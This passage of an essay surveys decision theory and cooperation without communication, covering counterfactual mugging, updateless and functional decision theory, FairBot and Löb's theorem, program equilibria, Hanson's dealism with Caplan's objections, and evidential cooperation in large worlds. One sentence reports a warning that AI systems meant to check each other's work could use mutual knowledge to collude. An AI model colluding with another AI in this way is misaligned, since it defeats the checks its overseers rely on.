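and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. Omega doesn't have to be perfect for this to hold. Paying is the better policy as long as Omega's predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract that penalised you for refusing, but you hear about it only after the coin has landed.

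Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, even though both would have recommended agreeing to the deal beforehand. An agent using LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* avoids this conflict by following the policy it would have chosen before learning its present situation, so it pays.

A symmetrical version shows the connection with trade. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 each time, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. The you who sees heads and the you who sees tails are like two traders who can never meet, each paying $100 so that the other receives $10,000.

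One commenter objected that a different being, "No-mega", might give $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose that before either appears, you expect No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so refusing is better once p is above about one third. Another commenter replied that you have no more reason to expect No-mega than a being who rewards the opposite behaviour, so the two cancel out. That reply is reasonable here, but it shows that an updateless agent's choices depend heavily on its earliest beliefs, including beliefs about beings it never meets, and that someone has to decide what those beliefs are.

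*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* presents the idea more gently, without changing the theory of rational choice. It treats paying as cooperating with your past self, who would have wanted you to pay. People who find it absurd to call paying rational may still think they owe something to their earlier plans.

### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Three related theories support acausal trades. The first is timeless decision theory, in which you choose as if setting the output of your own computation, as in Salamon's third diagram. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) presents it as an extension of causal diagrams that formalises Hofstadter's superrationality. Yudkowsky also argues that causal and evidential agents who could rewrite themselves would choose to imitate a timeless agent in a large class of problems. The theory supports a trade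 when the partner's prediction comes from the same computation as your choice. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes the theory's advice on that problem as seemingly undefined.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009. Dai treats each possible world as a computer program that runs the agent's decision procedure. When the agent observes something, it works out how all of these programs would run if its procedure gave each possible response. It picks the response with the best average result, using its original weights for the programs. In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent begins with $100. It pays because it ends up with $5,050 on average if its procedure pays and $100 if it doesn't.

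An updateless agent still uses evidence. In Dai's example, the agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white, and its best policy is to base each prediction on the balls that remain. The important feature for trade is that the agent considers every program its output affects, including ones where it benefits from a gift it will never see.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, describes the link between unlike agents most directly. An agent that follows it asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. A predictor with an accurate model of you in effect contains a "twin" of you, though its own mind can be quite different, so your decision function also determines what the predictor expects. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy for responding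 to observations, as an updateless agent does.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the theory with a one-sided exchange from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't make you pay but can detect lies 99% of the time. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, you should not pay once you are in the city. If being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, someone who would pay can expect to lose about $11,000, and someone who wouldn't can expect to lose about $990,000. They note that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, though many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. They suspect people pay partly because cheating someone who saved your life feels wrong.

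All three theories need an account of what would follow if a fixed calculation had a different result. Your decision function gives a certain output as a matter of logic, so supposing it gave another is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account, but they argue that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions, and that people are fairly good at judging how others will predict them. That may be enough for the driver in the desert, but it helps little with a distant stranger whose way of thinking you can only guess at.

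### When each waits for the other

In Parfit's case only the driver makes a prediction, but in a trade both sides do. Suppose each agent will give if and only if it predicts that the other will. If the first agent predicts by simulating the second, the simulated second agent simulates the first, which simulates the second, and so on forever, so neither ever acts.

Stopping after a fixed number of levels doesn't solve the problem, because if the last simulated agent keeps its resources by default, the one simulating it does the same, and so does every agent above. Logic alone doesn't determine whether the agents give either, because "I give if and only if you give" is consistent with both agents giving and with neither giving.

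Earlier programs that could read each other's source code cooperated only with exact copies of themselves. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program without this limit, called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it and defects otherwise. It searches for the proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that is also powerful enough to describe what programs do.

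FairBot cooperates only when it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program will cooperate, so no program can exploit it as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. But it isn't obvious what two FairBots will do when they play each other, because each will cooperate only if it can first prove that the other will.

### Löb's theorem and the proof

The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove a statement S whenever it can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".

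This is surprising because you might expect a reliable system to prove that conditional about every statement, even a false one such as 0 = 1. If the system proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would in effect prove that it never proves 0 = 1, meaning that it is consistent. By Löb's theorem, it would then also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

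To see what two FairBots do, let A be the statement "the first program cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second program cooperates with the first".

1. If A is provable, the second program will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" also provides a proof of each part. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
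4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the programs' source code and simple logic, so Peano arithmetic can prove the conclusion of step 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B".
6. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved it in an unpublished draft. The programs avoid the regress because neither has to run the other. Each searches through possible proofs, and a short proof can establish what both programs do without following every step of their calculations.

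The proof also shows why the programs end up cooperating, when mutual defection looked equally consistent. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. A rule that sounds more trusting is to cooperate unless there is a proof that the other will defect. Two programs that follow this rule defect against each other, by the same argument with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

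*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the argument and checks that two FairBots are in equilibrium. If you replace your FairBot with a program that defects against the other one, a sound proof system cannot prove that you cooperate. The other FairBot therefore defects, and you get 1 point instead of 3.

The two programs don't have to match. They can use different programming languages and even, within limits, different systems of axioms. The argument doesn't depend on what their owners want, so it covers traders with different goals as well as those with similar ones.

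### Whom to cooperate with

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 points when defecting would have earned it 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

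PrudentBot looks for its second proof in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because it finds no proof that this program cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires the added assumption, which Peano arithmetic can't prove.

Barasz and colleagues use a joke about the common cold to answer the worry that it is harsh to exploit a program that always cooperates. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital but doesn't, so you could describe it as cooperating with you, yet you wouldn't infect your friends to repay it. As in acausal trade, you have a reason to give only when the other side's behaviour depends on yours. But the example is persuasive partly because nobody cares about a virus, and an unconditional cooperator could be a generous person.

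No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues also don't think they have shown that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot dilemma. Their programs exchange source code perfectly and may need impossibly long computations, while people can read each other only a little.

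### Reasoners with limited time

A real program has to stop searching at some point, and a proof of limited length has no room for an endless chain of "I can prove that you can prove". Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) developed a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) states the result, two FairBots that consider only proofs up to length k will cooperate once k is large enough.

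Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put this theory into Lean, a program that checks proofs. They also settled an open problem: what happens when a FairBot with a limited search meets a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. With unlimited searches, neither would find the proof it was looking for, so FairBot would defect and the other program would cooperate.

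In his essay, Critch recommends a simpler tool, Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone cooperates. Suppose each agent cooperates if it can prove "if x is provable, then x is true". By the lemma, whose proof is only six lines long, x follows. Critch argues that agents can reach an acausal agreement much more efficiently through proofs and written arguments than through nested simulations, because each side can complete an argument about the other without an endless regress.

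### Programs that simulate each other

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program as opaque as a large neural network. But you can still run it, and Oesterheld's 2018 program does this with its opponent, except about 1% of the time, when it simply cooperates. Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that this program and FairBot cooperate with each other, so two programs don't need the same method of prediction to cooperate.

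Oesterheld's method fails when a program has to simulate two others. If each simulation starts two more 99% of the time, it produces 1.98 new ones on average, and the number can grow without end. Simulating only one player, chosen at random, doesn't always work. If you see that player defect, you can't tell whether the defection was unprovoked or was punishment for a third player, so you don't know whom to punish.

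Cooper and colleagues solve this with a shared list of random numbers:

1. Each program reads the list until it reaches a number below some small threshold. How far it has to read tells it which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in.
2. In the first round, it acts without simulating anyone.
3. In any later round, it simulates all the players in the earlier rounds, by giving them the same list with some of the first numbers removed. It then responds to what they did.

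Every simulation is of an earlier round, so the process always ends. The simulated programs can't detect that they are in a simulation, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last. With shared random numbers, these programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't achieve all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

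*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies players who watch a simulation of their own game before they move, while the simulated players watch a further simulation, and so on. It proves that this is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which later rounds count for less. Simulation can therefore give players a reason to cooperate in a game they actually play only once, just as the prospect of future rounds can in a repeated game. But simulation doesn't remove the equilibria in which everyone defects, which repeated games also have.

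All of these programs can read or run the program they are playing against, whereas acausal traders have only beliefs about each other. Duclaux and colleagues come closer to that situation by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program its opponent might be. If these probabilities are the same whatever the opponent is, the players are back in the ordinary dilemma, where defection dominates. In their computer experiments, as the programs learned more about each other, more cooperation was possible in equilibrium, and more emerged when successful programs were allowed to spread. Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a warning, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work could use the same knowledge to collude.

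## From 2009: Hanson's view of policy as deals, and Caplan's objections

The agents in the last few sections have to reach agreement without courts, and often without talking. People who argue about policy can usually talk to each other and use courts, but they still miss agreements that would benefit everyone, often because nobody has pointed them out. The economist Robin Hanson thinks economists do an important service when they find such agreements, and he calls this view of policy advice dealism. His version doesn't rely on superrationality or acausal trade, but Peter McCluskey later borrowed the word in *Dealism* (2017) for a moral system that makes room for both.

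### How an adviser finds a deal

Hanson set out his view of policy as deals in April 2009 in *On Liberty vs. Efficiency*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, shortly before a debate on whether economists should promote liberty or efficiency. He argued that people in conflict can fight, do nothing or make a deal, but are often unsure how they would fare under each possible deal. An adviser with a deserved reputation for neutrality can suggest deals from which most or all of them should expect to gain.

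To compare deals, the adviser estimates what each one is worth to each person in dollars, relative to the status quo. If you would need to be paid $50 to accept a deal, its value to you is minus $50. Hanson calls a deal efficient if these values add up to more than zero. The adviser relies on what economists call revealed preference, meaning what people's actions show they want, which may differ from what they say they want.

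Suppose a bar plays music until 2 a.m. and the people next door want to sleep. The residents say no amount of money could make up for the noise. The adviser looks at how much more people pay for similar flats on a quieter street, and estimates that closing the bar at midnight would be worth $4,000 a month to the residents as a group and cost the bar $3,000. The adviser also thinks of soundproofing, which neither side had considered. It would cost the bar $1,000 a month and be worth slightly less to the residents than early closing, $3,500, because some noise would still get through.

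| | Value to the residents | Value to the bar | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Close at midnight** | $4,000 | −$3,000 | $1,000 |
| **Soundproof the bar** | $3,500 | −$1,000 | $2,500 |

The bar will refuse both options unless the residents pay it. Suppose the two sides were about to settle on midnight closing with a payment of $3,500, which would leave each $500 better off. Soundproofing with a payment of $2,000 would leave the residents $1,500 better off and the bar $1,000 better off. Both sides prefer the second deal, so they accept it.

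The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. If these are the only options, soundproofing is on the frontier whatever the residents pay. Any payment between $1,000 and $3,500 would leave both sides better off than they are now, but each extra dollar for the bar comes from the residents. Hanson accepts that this part of the negotiation is zero-sum. The adviser can show the two sides where the frontier is, but they still have to bargain over a point on it.

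The result also depends on the starting point. The residents pay because the town currently allows the noise. If they had a right to silence, the bar would have to pay for the soundproofing and give them at least $500 for the remaining noise. It would still prefer this to closing at midnight. Gauthier's moral theory requires a rational starting position for the bargain, but Hanson begins with the status quo.

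Even after the bar and the residents find the deal, each has a reason to break it. If the residents pay and the bar does nothing, the bar gains $2,000 instead of $1,000. If the bar installs the soundproofing and the residents don't pay, the residents gain $3,500 instead of $1,500. Without a contract, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Hanson writes of deals that people might "make (and enforce)", and he takes the enforcement for granted.

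### Many deals at once

Compensating everyone who loses from a policy is often too expensive. Hanson instead proposes a "meta-deal", in which people agree to adopt efficient policies across many topics, with cash transfers where these are cheap. Someone who loses on one topic can expect to gain on others.

Suppose each policy gives one side $3,500 and costs the other $1,000, with no compensation, and you are equally likely to be on either side. After one decision, you have a 50% chance of being worse off. After ten decisions the chance is about 5%, and after twenty it is about 0.6%.

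This works only if your gains and losses are fairly independent. Hanson says that if economists estimated values fairly, you could expect to lose only if you had private information that their deals consistently hurt you more than they thought. That claim seems too strong when nobody compensates the losers. If the most efficient site for every noisy new facility is next to your house, you will keep losing even if the economists' estimates are correct. Dollar values also tend to favour the rich, who usually need more money to make up for the same inconvenience.

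Hanson worries more that economists may favour some people when they estimate values. He thinks that standard models, explicit statistics and peer review reduce this bias, but admits it is still widespread, especially on politically charged topics. He would like more use of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

Hanson treats minimal government as a good rule of thumb for finding efficient deals. He thinks the freer of two proposed deals is usually the more efficient, though governments can solve real coordination problems. As a private person he might fight for more liberty, but he thinks an adviser should not tell people what they should want.

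### What dealism claims

In a February 2012 passage that he quotes in *What Is Econ Advice?*, Hanson contrasted two views of what economists do when they recommend policies. On the morals view, they join a larger conversation about which actions are right. On the deals view, they help people in conflict find agreements. He thought academics with a scientific or technical style leaned towards the deals view, and those with a humanities style towards the morals view.

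His fullest statement is *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy* (2017). Critics often say that economists' methods rest on a naive theory of morality. Hanson replies that policy conversations don't have to be about morality. People also want to get what they want, and advice shared by several parties will influence them only if it persuades them that following it will help them. So they all have reason to want advisers who can point them towards the Pareto frontier.

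Hanson claims only that there is a large place for conversations that aren't about morality. He doesn't say that moral conversations should stop, or that every point on the frontier is fair. He says that dealism, unlike preference utilitarianism, does not claim that it is morally right to give everyone more of what they want. Because dealism makes no such moral claim, it is also not a form of contractarianism, the kind of moral theory Gauthier held.

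Morality still enters the calculation, because people want to be moral and to be seen as moral. Someone who pays an extra $2 for eggs from free-range hens shows roughly how much they care about the hens. Econlib's *Did Paul Romer Just Call for a Witch Hunt* quotes Hanson making this point in a dispute with the economist Paul Romer. He argued that when people act on their moral intuitions, economists can estimate the weight they give to morality and include it in the analysis. But this method weighs a moral concern only by how much the people who hold it are willing to pay, so the hens' own interests count only if someone cares about them.

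### Futarchy and the problem of hypocrisy

Hanson's best-known proposal applies the same idea to government. In futarchy, which *You Can Do Futarchy Yourself* dates to 2000, people "vote on values and bet on beliefs". It works as follows:

1. Voters choose a measure of how well the country is doing.
2. People propose policies.
3. Traders bet on what the measure will be if the government adopts a policy, and on what it will be otherwise.
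4. The government adopts the policy if the market expects it to raise the measure.
5. When the results are in, bets on adopted policies pay out.

If the measure were average household income in ten years, and the market's estimate was $52,000 with a tax reform and $51,000 without it, the reform would become law. Hanson recommends choosing one standard measure for nearly all big decisions.

Hanson describes futarchy as a dealist approach because it would make people say openly what they want and then give them more of it. But futarchy decides by vote much of what the bar and its neighbours had to settle by bargaining. A majority can choose a measure of welfare that leaves out what the minority cares about, so futarchy doesn't guarantee that everyone gains.

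Hanson thinks one of the strongest criticisms of futarchy is that people prefer hypocritical forms of government. They like to pretend to want some things while wanting others, which is easier when debates mix values with facts. Futarchy would separate the two, so pretending would be harder.

He thinks the same criticism applies to dealism. People want to seem more moral than they are, and treating policy debates as moral debates helps them do this. They may pretend to listen to pundits who talk about right and wrong while following economists who help them get what they want. People have even more reason to choose opinions that sound moral if their individual opinions have little effect on policy but their friends judge them by those opinions.

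Hanson concludes that dealism may be truer than most people want to admit. His argument explains why people might reject dealism even if it were correct, but it also makes dealism hard to test, because he can count it as support when people follow economists and say they are pretending when they prefer moral arguments. He would need evidence that people who talk about morality regularly act against it when following it would mean giving up something they want.

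### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, a friend of Hanson's, attacked dealism on the blog EconLog on 6 February 2012. He argued that although Hanson presents dealism as practical and concrete, it ignores basic facts about people.

Caplan objected that nobody takes Hanson's deals. Hanson had made unconventional proposals for decades, Caplan said, but none had been adopted or come close, and they appealed almost entirely to fans of economics, libertarianism, futurism and science fiction. Caplan argued that most people are too conventional to consider them, and that Hanson makes this worse by criticising conventional attitudes, whereas an estate agent would not criticise a client.

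Hanson replied that his work on prediction markets had led some companies to make voluntary changes that benefited everyone. But in a 2020 post reprinted in *Our Motives*, a collection on Arjun Panickssery's site, he reported that firms accepted prediction markets for small decisions but preferred more flexible methods for big ones. He thinks they preferred flexible methods because these let executives justify whatever suits them politically. This fits his view that people avoid saying clearly what they want, but it also supports Caplan, because an adviser has to offer deals that the people in charge will accept. Still, Hanson's trouble selling his own ideas doesn't show that economists in general can't find useful deals.

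Caplan also argued that people often have better ways than deals to get what they want, such as persuasion, moralising, trickery and bullying. He said that the Pope would baffle Catholics if he offered them a deal not to have abortions, but that millions listen when he says abortion is wrong. Caplan's other example was that someone who bumps into an angry drunk in a bar should apologise rather than offer money.

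Hanson conceded that deals aren't the only way to get what you want, and that how well they work depends on the person and the situation. But he thought many deals were implicit. When you ask to cut into a queue because you are in a hurry, you offer deference and a future favour in return. This reply could also cover the drunk, who gets deference from your apology. But if every polite request is a deal, it is hard to say what isn't a deal. The Pope is a harder case, because he changes what people want, whereas Hanson's adviser takes their wants as given.

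Caplan's third objection was that dealism is itself a moral view. He suspected that Hanson thinks it is right to keep agreements, and wrong to be conventional and stubborn or to fight someone who offers a reasonable deal. There is some support for this in Hanson's 2009 post, where he calls the neutral adviser's role "noble and important" and says he is proud that economists often fill it.

Hanson could admit all this without giving up dealism. A doctor may have moral reasons for treating patients, but patients can benefit without sharing them. Caplan's objection is stronger where enforcement fails. If the residents can avoid paying the bar without being caught, dealism gives them no reason to pay. Anyone who thinks they should pay anyway needs some other reason, perhaps a moral one.

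The next day Caplan softened his criticism of Hanson but not of dealism. He judged scholars by the important truths they discovered, and by that standard he considered Hanson a great success. By the dealist standard, he said, almost every scholar we admire is a failure, and the successes are people like Jonathan Gruber, a leading architect of Obamacare. Caplan took this as a reductio ad absurdum of dealism, but Hanson hadn't claimed that scholars are only as good as the deals they bring about. He was describing how advisers can help people choose policies.

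In a 2015 post, Caplan argued that Hanson fails as a dealist but excels as a moralist. He thought Hanson had changed the moral convictions of hundreds of people with original arguments, such as his case for cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later). One reader replied that Hanson's work on betting markets had convinced him that bets on terrorism, which he had found reprehensible, could be praiseworthy. This suggests that Hanson sometimes got people to consider his proposals by first changing their moral views.

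### The bet

In his 2012 reply, Hanson offered a bet about how economists would most like to describe their policy recommendations. He gave three options: arguing for the morality of actions, helping groups find and make deals, and showing off to impress other academics. He bet that at least 25% would choose deals.

Caplan expected 80% to choose deals from that list, so they had nothing to bet on. But he thought Hanson had left out two popular answers, identifying the policies that are best for society and finding efficient ways to advance one's own political goals. He gave separate forecasts for the longer list:

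| | Three options | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| **Morals** | 15% | 5% |
| **Deals** | 80% | 20% |
| **Showing off** | 5% | 5% |
| **Social welfare** | not offered | 50% |
| **Smart partisanship** | not offered | 20% |

On Caplan's figures, Hanson would easily win with his own list and narrowly lose with the longer one. Caplan suggested surveying economics bloggers on the question, but his later posts on dealism mention no result. The answers would have been hard to interpret anyway. One reader pointed out that people usually help others make deals because deals improve social welfare, so the options overlap. Another thought economists might choose "social welfare" because it makes them look good, which is the kind of behaviour Hanson expects.

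### Deals with the dead and the unborn

Hanson's deals are ordinary causal ones. Each side acts because of what the other will do in return, or because courts or concern for its reputation give it a reason to keep its word. None of these posts relies on superrationality or acausal trade. Hanson has also written about deals with people who can't answer, and he looks to enforcement there too.

*Ancestor Worship is Efficient*, from around 2010, starts from the idea that economists' measure of efficiency can include the wishes of the dead, because it counts what people want whether or not they live to see it. Hanson reports that interest rates were above 9% a year from 3000 BC to 1350 AD, so a dollar invested over that period would have grown by a factor of more than 10^162. Taken literally, the efficiency measure then implies that we should spend almost any sum to do something an ancestor in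 3000 BC would have paid a dollar for.

Hanson doesn't recommend this, since it would bankrupt us. He blames the absurd result on laws that limit how long the dead can control their property. He thinks many people would leave money to grow in a trust that later paid their distant descendants to remember their names or pray to their gods. If courts enforced such trusts, the savings would push interest rates down, and the wishes of distant ancestors would count for less.

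Readers objected that this isn't a deal, because people who don't exist yet can't refuse or negotiate the terms. Hanson could answer that descendants are free to turn the money down. If the ancestor would otherwise have spent it, they lose nothing. But if the ancestor would have left it to them without conditions, the trust makes them worse off without their consent.

Hanson also relies on ordinary incentives in *Future Generations*, an episode of the podcast he hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard. Callard asks why people would go on treating each other well if they knew they were the last generation. Hanson compares the problem to a repeated prisoner's dilemma and suggests that cooperation can survive as long as no generation knows it is the last. The comparison is loose, because later generations can't reward or punish people who have already died. Hanson adds that people value being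 part of a longer human story, which gives them a reason to care about the future without any exchange. Enforcement is also central to his more recent writing. In September 2026 he wrote of morality that "we coordinate together to define and then enforce shared morals".

A reader of the post on ancestors gave a real example from the biologist Richard Dawkins. William of Wykeham, a rich bishop, founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, partly so that its members would pray for his soul, and provided for ten chaplains. By Dawkins's time there was one chaplain, and the college said two prayers a year for Wykeham. Drescher's argument might give the fellows a reason to continue, because a founder who foresaw that they would stop might never have given the money. But this applies only if Wykeham's gift depended on a good prediction of what people would do centuries later. The kind of trust Hanson proposes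 would end the payments if the college stopped praying.

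## 2017 to 2023: cooperation with distant strangers, its conditions and its terms

The people in Hanson's deals can usually talk to each other, and courts or reputation enforce their agreements. In 2017 Oesterheld proposed deals without communication or enforcement, between civilisations too far apart ever to exchange a signal. If we do something that distant strangers value, this is evidence that strangers who reason as we do are doing something we value. Oesterheld called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, and later writers call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

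The proposal combines superrationality with the cosmological claim that the universe probably contains a vast number of civilisations. Oesterheld thinks neither idea has much practical effect alone. People on Earth know too much about each other for superrationality to matter often, and civilisations we can't affect seem irrelevant to our decisions.

### The donation game

Oesterheld starts with a variant of Hofstadter's letter. The organiser picks 20 players because they think alike about strange problems. Each can cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which earns the defector $5. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 19 × $2 = $38, and if everyone defects, each gets $5. A lone defector gets $43 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Defecting is dominant because it leaves a player $5 better off whatever the others do.

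If your cooperating raises each other player's chance of cooperating by d, you can expect 38d dollars more from them, at a cost of $5. On the evidential calculation, cooperating pays when d is above 5/38, or about 13%. The threshold falls as the group grows, from 50% with five other players to 0.25% with 1,000.

### How weak links add up

Oesterheld expects real agents to be much less alike than the players in his game. He supposes that 99.99% of agents have no link with us, and that our cooperating makes each of the remaining 0.01% only 1% more likely to cooperate. If that 0.01% amounts to a billion agents, we can still expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

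This argument multiplies a tiny chance by a huge number, as does Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so enormous that even a minute chance of getting it seems to justify handing over your wallet. Oesterheld replies that the mugger's reward almost certainly never comes, whereas here some extra cooperation almost certainly does. If each of a million balls in a box has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, you can be nearly sure that the box holds many blue balls. This works only if the chances are mostly independent. If it is a mistake to treat our choices as evidence about distant strangers, it is a mistake about all billion of them, so their number doesn't reduce that risk.

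The donation game also exaggerates what one agent can do, because each cooperator helps everybody, and no civilisation has the resources for that. The number of cooperators still matters, however, if agents care about what happens everywhere. In Oesterheld's example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering remains. They could reduce it by one more unit, or create a happy and creative society worth 100 units to agents with other values. Elsewhere, someone who cares about art lives in a fascinating world full of wars and blood sports, and could relieve much of the suffering with few resources. Both gain if both help other values when they give up little by doing so.

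To see the effect of numbers, suppose there are N other agents and m equally common sets of values. Each agent can produce 1 unit of what it values itself, or g units of what agents with some other set of values want. If you cooperate:

1. You give up 1 unit of what you value.
2. About Nd more agents cooperate. Of these, Nd/m share your values, and each of them also gives up 1 unit.
3. Another Nd/m of them happen to choose your values to help, producing g units each.

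Cooperating is therefore worthwhile when g is above 1 + m/(Nd). With 19 other agents, two sets of values and a link of 1%, help must be worth about 11.5 times what the helper gives up. With a billion other agents, a hundred sets of values and the same link, the ratio falls to 1.00001. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, reaches a similar result with a more general model. When there are enough agents, what you achieve locally for your own values is negligible compared with what all the others do.

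As evidence that so many agents exist, Oesterheld quotes the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called an infinite universe the simplest and most popular model. Oesterheld adds that someone who gives a large universe only a 50% chance should still mostly act as if it were real, since their choices would matter much more in it. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who cares about average welfare, whose influence would be greater in a small universe.

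An infinite universe raises a further problem. If infinitely many agents cooperate whatever we do, 10 million more, or even infinitely many more, may not increase the total. Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents but acknowledges that a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite.

None of this gives a causal decision theorist a reason to cooperate, because our choice doesn't cause any of the distant cooperation. A causal decision theorist who expected to be copied tomorrow would commit today to cooperating with the copies, but the distant civilisations will not come from copying us. Treutlein mentions an argument that even slight confidence in evidential decision theory is enough reason to cooperate, because so much more is at stake if it is right. That argument requires a way to compare the stakes under two theories that disagree about which consequences count.

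### Who can take part

ECL requires agents who make decisions as we do but have different goals, since agents with the same goals have little to trade. Oesterheld thinks there are many such agents, because a decision theory covers how to reach goals but doesn't specify them. He imagines a donation game for twenty sadists, where the payoffs are hours spent torturing someone. The usual argument gives them a reason to cooperate, even though the results would be dreadful. He also notes that Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik both reject purely causal reasoning but have very different values.

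The agents must also act for similar reasons. If you cooperate because of superrationality, your choice is no evidence of how nineteen players who always mock superrationality will choose.

For us to cooperate with distant strangers, they must care about what happens in places they will never see. Someone who only wants to keep their own promises, or cares only about their own planet, gains nothing from our help. Oesterheld invents the Namuhs, who think about these problems much as we do but care only about other Namuhs. Their bodies couldn't exist under our laws of physics, so we can do nothing for them. Human concern also fades with distance. Most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby pond but give little to distant charities.

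A harder requirement is that we know what the others value. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile. A mind that understood all of them except our dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. If human values are that easy to get wrong, we seem to have little hope of serving the values of unknown aliens.

Oesterheld answers that we don't have to benefit any particular species. An attempt that misses one species will still help another if the values of evolved beings lie close together, but it may help nobody if those values form small clusters with large gaps between them. He doesn't know which is true, and hopes the study of biological and cultural evolution will provide weak evidence. He recommends moral reflection, pluralism and ordinary cooperation, and making sure that our descendants, who should be better at working out what others want, take part in ECL.

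Even with perfect knowledge, two agents may have nothing to gain from cooperating. Suppose a queen wants only paperclips, a king in another universe wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel. Every ton that one uses for the other's goal is a ton lost to their own, so the helper gives up at least as much as the other gains.

### Why ignorance helps

Oesterheld uses another story to explain why cooperators must not know too much about each other's choices. In the donation game, you have written C, for cooperate, on your postcard and taken it to the post office. A postal worker there has handled these games for years and can predict the players almost perfectly. You learn that 18 of the other 19 players will defect, and the worker hands back your card and a pen so that you can change your choice.

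If you believe the prediction, your own choice no longer changes what you expect of the others, so you earn $5 more by switching to D. But the postal workers tell every player what the others will do, and this makes them all defect. They would have defected even if told that everyone else would cooperate. Each player can use the information, but they would all be better off if nobody had it. Oesterheld calls this "lack of knowledge is evidential power". An updateless player would cooperate anyway, because they would have settled on a policy before reaching the post office.

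Knowing what the others choose undermines superrational cooperation, so distant civilisations make good partners in this respect, since no news of their choices can reach us. Knowing how the others choose doesn't do this damage and can even help, as it did in Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with programs.

### Help that nobody returns

Drescher had argued that the person you help doesn't have to be the one who helps you, and Oesterheld extends this to strangers who could never return the favour. In his donation ladder, players stand in a long line without knowing their place in it, and each can give $5 to the next player or keep $2. You can never repay the player behind you, even if the game is repeated. But that player is in the same position as you, so if you give, they probably give too. Ignoring the small chance that you are first in line, you gain on average by giving if it raises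 the probability that they give by more than 40 percentage points.

The argument fails if the players know their places. The first player has nobody behind them, so they keep the $2. The second foresees this and does the same, and so on. As in the postal-worker case, an updateless player would still give.

In a larger version, a powerful civilisation discovers a primitive one, which can neither help it nor fight back. The powerful civilisation's advisers want to destroy the primitive one and take its resources. But sparing it would be evidence that still more powerful civilisations spare those they discover. A civilisation that knows it is the most powerful of all does not have this reason to spare others, unless it is updateless.

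In the online post *invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse wide*, Oesterheld adds that we only need to know beforehand that the other civilisations reason about such problems the way we do. They don't need to be able to check whether we helped them. In ordinary cooperation you can sometimes profit by only appearing to help, but here, if we talk about cooperation and do very little, we should expect similar agents to do the same.

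Oesterheld thinks we can safely exclude agents who never cooperate superrationally, because every agent who does cooperate this way knows the rule won't exclude them. A narrower rule that happens to suit us is risky for the same reason as the rule "everyone cooperates except me".

### Three objections

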